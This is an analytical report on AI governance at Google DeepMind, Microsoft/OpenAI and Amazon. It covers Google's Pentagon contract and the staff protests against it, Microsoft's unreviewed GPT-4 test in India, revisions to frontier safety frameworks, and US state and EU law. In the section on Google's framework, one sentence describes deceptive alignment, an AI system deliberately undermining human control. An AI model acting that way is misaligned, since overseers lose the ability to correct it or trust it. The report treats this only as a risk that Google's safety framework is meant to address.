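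A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the unit that sells to governments, called the contract an extension of a November agreement and said Google still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) relays a report that Google had proposed conditions similar to Anthropic's. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in February for insisting on contractual guarantees. If the report is right, Google asked for some limits but accepted language it probably can't enforce.

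The clause on filters could affect the frontier framework. If a future Gemini model reached Google's critical level for cyberattacks, Google might judge the remaining risk acceptable because filters block most requests for malicious code. If the Pentagon then asked for looser filters, someone would have to decide whether that judgement still held for the classified version. No public account mentions whether the people who run the framework considered this before Google signed. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full control over its safety systems under its own Pentagon contract.

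The framework has no threshold for conventional autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't have settled the main argument anyway. The decision therefore involved weighing benefits against risks under the group-wide AI Principles.

### How the laboratory's leaders and staff responded

The laboratory's leaders didn't publicly oppose this approach. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president for global affairs, described a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against the Principles, according to Claw Times, whose summary draws on a report of a recording. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach and that Google should work with democratically elected governments.

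More than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the request openly. The signatories argued that Google couldn't know how a customer used its models on classified networks, and so couldn't prevent harmful uses.

Turner concentrated on a few influential people. He organised a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, asking Dean to resist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for a body to review sensitive contracts. The chief scientist would have appointed its seven members, two of them from Google's cloud business. The body could have delayed a contract by up to ten days but not blocked it. If Google's managers overrode its advice, all the company's AI employees would have learned of it from a yearly report.

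The proposal would have given the laboratory and the sales organisation a procedure for handling disagreements, which the companies' frameworks don't provide. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. Turner says they never did, though members of their staff seemed enthusiastic. Meanwhile, managers assured him that Google wouldn't accept the Pentagon's terms. Google signed the deal without announcing it internally, and Transformer reports that employees found out from news stories shared in group chats.

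Turner's essay is first-hand but one-sided, and he declines to describe his most important conversation, a lunch with Dean. It does include evidence against his position. Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner accepts that Google's process can stop some military work, but argues that such a review can catch only an obvious weapons project. Reviewers can't weigh the benefits and harms of a general contract if they will never learn what the customer does with the model.

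He seems right about that. Reviewers could estimate the range of likely uses before signing, but they couldn't correct the estimate later.

The table applies each commitment to two invented requests.

| Commitment | Form | AI that plans repairs for fighter jets | Weapon that selects and attacks people on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of sale, 2014 | Reported promise, unpublished | Excluded | Excluded |
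| AI Principles, 2018 | Company policy | Allowed | Excluded |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Public signature by DeepMind and individuals | Allowed | Excluded |
| AI Principles, 2025 | Company policy | Depends on benefits and risks | Depends on benefits and risks |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Contract, terms reported by the press | Allowed if lawful | Discouraged, probably without legal force |

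Google deleted two specific prohibitions from its principles, though Hassabis has insisted that the principles haven't changed. He may have meant that the underlying aim of doing more good than harm was the same, but that aim is broad enough to allow almost any decision.

Whether Google broke the 2018 pledge is less clear. The contract permits a wide range of uses, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon has put Gemini into an autonomous weapon. A signatory could argue that selling a general model isn't the same as supporting such weapons. Turner answers that Google gave up the means of finding out whether Gemini is used in them.

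Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes the resignations of Turner, Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight wasn't good enough for classified military use. Google responded that employees have channels for raising ethical concerns and are protected from retaliation. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the contracts.

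Dean also left, on 5 August, but did not publicly indicate that the Pentagon deal was the reason. On the same day, Google announced that Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive and become chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, runs the laboratory without that title and reports to Pichai. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reports that employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis had also reported to Pichai, so the reporting line may have changed little. Sen attributes the laboratory's troubles to delayed models and departures as well as the fight over defence contracts.

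The group's position therefore prevailed over the condition that DeepMind's founders reportedly set in 2014. But by 2026 the laboratory's leader publicly supported the group's position, so the staff lost the dispute to managers at both the laboratory and the group. There is no recorded case of Google overruling a refusal by Google DeepMind's leaders to supply a model.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

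The second dispute was between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but not its parent company, and the two had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release.

In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested its Bing chatbot the previous November under the name "Sidney". Users had already complained about it. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with pointing out the evidence. These reports established that the test had happened, but the safety board's role emerged only later.

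After a former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that an early version of the model had supplied some of the results and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

The New Yorker returned to the case in April 2026, in an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of the article, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If this is accurate, the product team knew of an objection and disregarded it, which is more serious than forgetting to complete paperwork.

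Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, confirmed in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because people who skip the review of a fairly harmless model may do the same with a dangerous one.

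The board apparently had no way to stop Microsoft. A company that has a working copy of a model can deploy it unless someone else controls the servers or can enforce a contract. The agreement to seek approval depended on the product team's cooperation, and nobody has reported a penalty for ignoring it.

OpenAI's managers may not have consistently followed the process either. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports a claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't pass on news of the India test, and notes that the company's lead counsel disputed the allegations. In a separate incident, Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified this was untrue.

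This evidence came out in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, so his lawyers had reason to select the most damaging episodes. They also presented David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance who charged $1,500 an hour. He testified that directors shouldn't accept a skipped safety review even if the model later proves safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. His argument holds regardless of his fee, because a safe outcome doesn't show that anyone had good reason to expect it.

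Neither company seems to have announced what became of the joint board, but OpenAI has described new arrangements for its own releases. In December 2023 it announced that its executives would decide on releases with advice from a safety group, and that its directors could reverse those decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of its board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*.

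These changes strengthen oversight inside OpenAI, but they don't clearly replace a body that could examine what Microsoft did with OpenAI's models. Microsoft would probably rely on its own internal rules if a similar case arose.

### Amazon and the disputes that stay private

Amazon's AGI organisation appears to have had no public dispute with the rest of the company over AI rules. Amazon employees have protested about AI, notably in 2018, when some asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. That disagreement was between staff and management over a cloud product and did not involve a lab's own rules.

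Amazon may have fewer conflicts of this kind because it built its AI organisation internally and never negotiated special terms with the founders of an independent laboratory. A disagreement between its model developers and AWS would be an ordinary dispute between departments, which their common superior could settle quickly. Amazon's two sets of rules may still conflict, even though no cases are public.

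Quiet settlements also distort the record at the other two companies. Suppose a laboratory has 40 serious disputes with its parent over ten years and wins 30 of them. A victory rarely reaches the press, because the people who objected are satisfied and stay in their jobs. If journalists learn of 5% of the laboratory's wins and 50% of its losses, the expected public record is:

- wins: 30 × 0.05 = 1.5
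- losses: 10 × 0.5 = 5

In this invented example, the laboratory would appear to lose about 77% of its disputes (5 ÷ 6.5), although it won 75%. Secrecy can also hide a laboratory's losses, because employees who lose may sign confidentiality agreements or decide that complaining would end their careers. A company may also publicise a refusal that makes it look responsible.

The two cases show that a parent or a product team can prevail, but not how often this happens. In both, the unit that dealt with customers went ahead, and the people who might have objected had no formal power to stop it. Google's withdrawal from the drone contract is easy to miss, but it is the only outcome in the public record of the Pentagon dispute that wasn't a defeat for the staff.

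## How the rules are changed and which ones the law enforces

Google could delete the weapons exclusions from its AI Principles without outside permission because the Principles are company policy, which a company can normally change whenever it likes. The frontier frameworks also began as voluntary documents, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. New York will impose the same requirement from January 2027, and the EU imposes related duties. A company that breaks a promise may therefore face a fine or only bad publicity, depending on which document contained the promise.

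### Who approves a change

Of the three companies, Microsoft has the most specific rules for amending its frontier framework. At least once a year, it holds "an explicit discussion" about how to improve the framework. The Chief Responsible AI Officer, who leads the Office of Responsible AI, reviews every update before the company adopts it, and Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adoption. It's unclear whether the officer can reject an update, and Microsoft decides which revisions are material.

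Microsoft's public accounts of the Responsible AI Standard don't include a similar promise. A rule like the framework's would have required the company to publish the text of the 2026 edition, which it doesn't appear to have done. The difference may be justified, since the Standard is a working manual for thousands of products and parts of it could help an attacker.

In the September 2025 edition of its framework, Google promised to update the document at least once a year. In April 2026 it replaced "updated" with "reviewed", so it can now meet the commitment without changing the document. Google didn't include this change in its list of revisions.

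In February 2025 Google also promised to publish substantive revisions "as appropriate". The current section on updates no longer includes this promise, although Google has published all four editions. Google DeepMind announced the latest edition by adding a passage to its blog post about the previous one. It was the only edition without a press release, according to the GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

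| Document | Company's review | Who reviews changes | Promise to publish changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | At least yearly | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Material revisions within 30 days |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | At least yearly | Unnamed governance bodies | None in the current section on updates |
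| Google's AI Principles | "When the need arises" | Undisclosed | None known |
| Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework | At least yearly | Undisclosed | None known |
| Amazon's Responsible AI Governance Program | Undisclosed | Central governance team keeps policies up to date | None known |

All three companies have a timetable for their frontier framework, and none has published one for its group-wide rules.

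### Microsoft's framework in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025, before California and New York passed their laws. It revised the framework a year later and, in the change log, linked the revision to those laws and to the EU's code of practice. The changes affect which models Microsoft tests, what it tests them for and how often.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
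|---|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Those that teams optimise for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft expects to have them | Those covered by frontier-model requirements in law | Narrower for efficient models |
| Compute trigger | More than 10²⁶ FLOP in pre-training | Whatever the laws set, including the EU's 10²⁵ | Wider |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate trigger | Fine-tuning that takes over a third of the base model's compute | Wider |
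| Risks tracked | Three | Five, two of them without thresholds | Wider |
| Screening stages | During and after pre-training, and before deployment | The same, and also after post-training | Wider |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the deployed model's risk | Narrower |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Less frequent |
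| Publication of revisions | "Where appropriate" | Material ones within 30 days | Stronger |

If a team trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and expected it to lead the field in reasoning, that expectation alone would require a screening under the 2025 text. Under the 2026 text, Microsoft would have to screen the model only if a law covered it, and the model is below every compute figure in the three laws that Microsoft names. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but only if it knows about them.

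Suppose another team uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model designed for speed, and nobody expects it to set records. The 2026 text requires a screening if Microsoft offers the model in the EU, whereas the 2025 text didn't require one. The new test is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on what a team says it expects, but it could miss a small model that turns out to be unusually capable.

Microsoft also dropped its definition of "frontier capabilities". In 2025, it defined them as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most general abilities. The framework therefore didn't require deeper tests for dangerous abilities on a model that only matched its best competitors. The 2026 text still makes those tests depend on "frontier capabilities" but doesn't define the term. Evaluators can now, sensibly, test a model that equals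 its competitors, but outsiders no longer have a published standard for judging whether a model should have been tested.

The largest reduction is for models already in service. A model that stayed on sale unchanged for 18 months would have had three repeat assessments under the 2025 rules but might have none under the 2026 rules, although Microsoft still does the simpler screening every six months. Repeating the full tests on an unchanged model can be worthwhile, because evaluators may have found better ways to draw out its abilities. Microsoft writes in its change log that it adjusted the schedule to align with "emerging industry standards". It may still be repeating the full tests every six months, but its framework no longer requires it to.

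### Google's two announcements on 4 February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google announced revisions to its Frontier Safety Framework and its AI Principles in one blog post. The revisions made the framework more specific and the principles less specific.

The first edition of Google's framework, as summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In version 2.0, Google widened biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also recommended a level of protection against theft for each threshold on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google removed autonomy as a separate area because the new section covered most of the same danger.

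The main new procedure was for release. The first edition had several levels of safeguards, and Google now applied the middle level's process to every model that reached a misuse threshold. Developers have to write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. General release "takes place only after the appropriate corporate governance body" accepts that argument. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that all critical capabilities warrant this thoroughness.

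In version 2.0, Google also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The overview of the current edition no longer includes that condition.

Google's AI Principles changed in the opposite direction. Design Principles FTW's *Google AI Principles* (2024) preserves an earlier copy, where Google describes them as partly an effort to establish "specific application areas we will not pursue". Google later deleted its list of four such areas, and Bicheno (2025) then reprinted it in *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well, it has others*. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the new wording on oversight and international law.

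| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technologies that "cause or are likely to cause" it | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific wording |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific wording |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles |

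The old list already allowed Google to accept a material risk of overall harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it, so that rule changed less than it may appear from the table. The rules on weapons and surveillance weakened more. A reviewer could reject a targeting system under the old list without estimating its benefits, but under the new Principles the reviewer has to weigh those benefits against the harm.

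Google justified the revision by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. It also said it would consider whether a customer needed specially developed technology or only widely available general-purpose technology. That distinction would favour contracts for a standard Gemini model, including the defence contracts that Google later signed.

Bicheno criticised Google for not highlighting the deletion in the blog post, which presents the three new headings but doesn't mention the old list. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), published on the morning of the announcement, covered only the framework. A day later, Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) focused on what Google had removed. A reader who followed only one of the two documents would have got the wrong impression of the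 company's direction.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must have a framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025). A group therefore can't avoid the duty by training its model in a small subsidiary.

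*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, secures its models and uses internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the framework. The statute doesn't require a board committee, an internal auditor or an independent veto over releases.

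The developer must review the framework every year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

California enforces whatever the developer has promised and sets few minimum standards of its own. If a company's framework bars the release of any model that reaches its cyber threshold until executives accept a safety case, releasing such a model without their acceptance breaks the law. But if the company first amends the framework to make the safety case optional, the same release may be lawful. The company could publish the amendment and its reasons after the release, as long as it met the 30-day deadline.

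The law is also weak at detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation wants stronger federal rules, but its description of how enforcement works is fair. The law protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests for weapons knowledge might well qualify, but a responsible AI champion who reviews recruitment tools probably wouldn't.

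California's law may not yet bind all three companies. Public figures for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 imply that training used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning, roughly 6% of the state's threshold. Unless Microsoft has trained or started training a much larger model, its framework remains voluntary in California. Whether the law binds Amazon also depends on how much compute its largest Nova models required.

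New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Act also requires large developers to publish a framework. The law firm Davis Polk says the new office and the state's attorney general share enforcement.

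New York legislators softened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also adopted California's revenue test for defining large developers, in place of one based on compute. The new office's power to make rules may matter more than the fines, since the office could demand details that California leaves to the companies.

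A federal law could displace both states' rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes this pre-emption as a stated goal of the US government. Pre-emption would also automatically narrow Microsoft's framework, because Microsoft ties its scope to applicable laws. The effect might be small while the EU's lower compute threshold remained in force.

### What the European Union requires

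The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The requirement for a written framework comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act. The Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all signed it.

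Under the Code, a signatory has to write a safety and security framework, follow it, assess it at least yearly and give it to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory publishes a summary only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European public may therefore see less than California's public does, even though European regulators may see more.

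The Code sets stricter requirements for internal governance than California's law does. Signatories must define who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risk at every level of the organisation. METR's sample framework draws mainly on the Code, so it has sections on defining responsibilities and on reports about the risks of internal use. Google's April 2026 framework says, in wording close to the Code's, that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". Google may have told the AI Office privately who holds those responsibilities.

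| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public, with permitted redactions | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Duty to follow it | Yes, by statute | Modelled on California's | Through the Code, as a way to comply with the Act |
| Internal governance | Company describes its own practices | Modelled on California's | Code assigns oversight, management, monitoring and independent checks |
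| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ enormously. A company with $300 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be 3% of that revenue, or $9 billion.

### Whether any of these laws reaches the group-wide standards

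None of these laws requires a company to publish or follow its group-wide responsible AI standard. California's statute refers to the developer's frontier models, so a spam filter or a CV-ranking tool doesn't fall under it merely because the same company also trains a frontier model. Mayer Brown writes that California's framework "applies to the organization", which could wrongly suggest that it covers everything the company does.

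The law could still reach some group-wide rules because the frontier frameworks refer to them. Microsoft's framework allows the company to deploy a low- or medium-risk model "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements". If the law covers the model and a team releases it without the programme's review, the state could argue that Microsoft has broken its frontier framework. Amazon promises in its framework to incorporate the framework into its governance programme, and failing to do so could also be a breach. Both companies could reply that the law concerns catastrophic risk and that a skipped fairness check is unrelated to it. No court appears to have ruled on this, but the reply seems fairly strong for a fairness check and weaker for a missed safety review.

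California can also enforce its ban on misleading statements. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risks and how a large developer manages them, as well as statements about compliance with its framework. If a company claimed in its responsible AI report that specialists check whether every frontier model could help with weapons, when they had checked only half, the attorney general might have a case even though the claim isn't in the frontier framework. This would punish the false statement but wouldn't oblige the company to check the other half.

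Other laws regulate many of the same subjects as the group-wide standards. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, and ordinary laws already prohibit discrimination and the misuse of personal data. A company that releases an unfair recruitment tool may break those laws whether or not its own standard prohibits it. But the regulator would be enforcing the law, and any stricter promise in the company's standard would usually remain voluntary.

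### The incentive to move promises

Lawyers at these companies have reason to be careful about what goes into a frontier framework, because a specific promise there, such as repeating every weapons test twice a year, can become the basis for a legal claim. The same promise in an unpublished group-wide manual creates much less risk. A company could also reduce the risk by keeping the promise in the framework but making it too vague to break.

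California requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including thresholds and cybersecurity, so a developer can't move its entire approach to them into another document. But the statute mainly requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It can do that with a fairly general description and keep the detailed commitments elsewhere.

The fines alone provide little incentive. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of breaking a promise, and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding out. With California's maximum penalty, the expected fine is:

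0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million = $20,000

At the EU's maximum for the company with $300 billion in revenue, it would be:

0.1 × 0.2 × $9 billion = $180 million

The European figure is a maximum, which regulators seldom impose, and the Commission would have to show that a company breached the Act, not just that it broke a promise. The figure is still large enough to influence what lawyers advise. An investigation would also cost money, expose internal documents and take up executives' time, which could worry a company more than a $1 million fine.

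The opposing argument is that legal duties make a frontier framework more valuable. Anthropic, which publishes its own framework, argues that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. However, a developer can still abandon a commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic also valued the penalties for developers that don't keep their commitments. Anthropic has an interest here too, since the law holds its competitors to practices Anthropic says it already follows.

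The strongest evidence that companies distinguish between enforceable and voluntary promises also comes from Anthropic. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other laws, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. The GovAI researcher reports that OpenAI has also published a separate compliance framework. The researcher considers the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes that Google doesn't appear to have followed. Neither case shows that a developer moved a promise to escape enforcement, and because all the documents concern frontier risks, they are weak evidence about group-wide standards.

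Microsoft now reviews its framework yearly instead of every six months, and Google has replaced a yearly update with a yearly review. Both now match California's legal minimum. This suggests that companies may treat the legal minimum as the normal standard and drop promises that exceed it. The harm is probably slight, because a yearly update isn't valuable in itself.

Other changes strengthened the companies' commitments. Microsoft replaced a vague promise with a 30-day publication rule, which is also in line with California's deadline. Google introduced its lower "tracked" capability levels and raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect. If fear of enforcement were the main influence on these documents, neither company would have had much reason to add commitments. CSIS offers a partial explanation. It found that the state bills that became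 law were the more modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice. Companies have less reason to weaken their commitments under such laws, which also require fewer improvements.

Google's revisions of 4 February 2025 are better evidence of how easily a company can change its group-wide principles when no law requires it to keep them than of companies moving promises into less enforceable documents. Google made the revisions before the EU's Code was final in July and before California's governor signed SB 53 in September. It also deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance rather than moving them, and they were already in a less enforceable document.

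There is no documented case of Microsoft, Google or Amazon moving a promise from its frontier framework to its group-wide standard to avoid legal liability, but such a move would be hard to detect. When Microsoft stopped promising to repeat its deeper assessments every six months, it may have moved the requirement to the frontier-model part of its new Standard or dropped it. Outsiders can't tell which without the Standard's text. Microsoft could answer the question by listing each promise it removes from the framework and stating where, if anywhere, it still applies. Its change log explains the less frequent reviews of the framework only as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".
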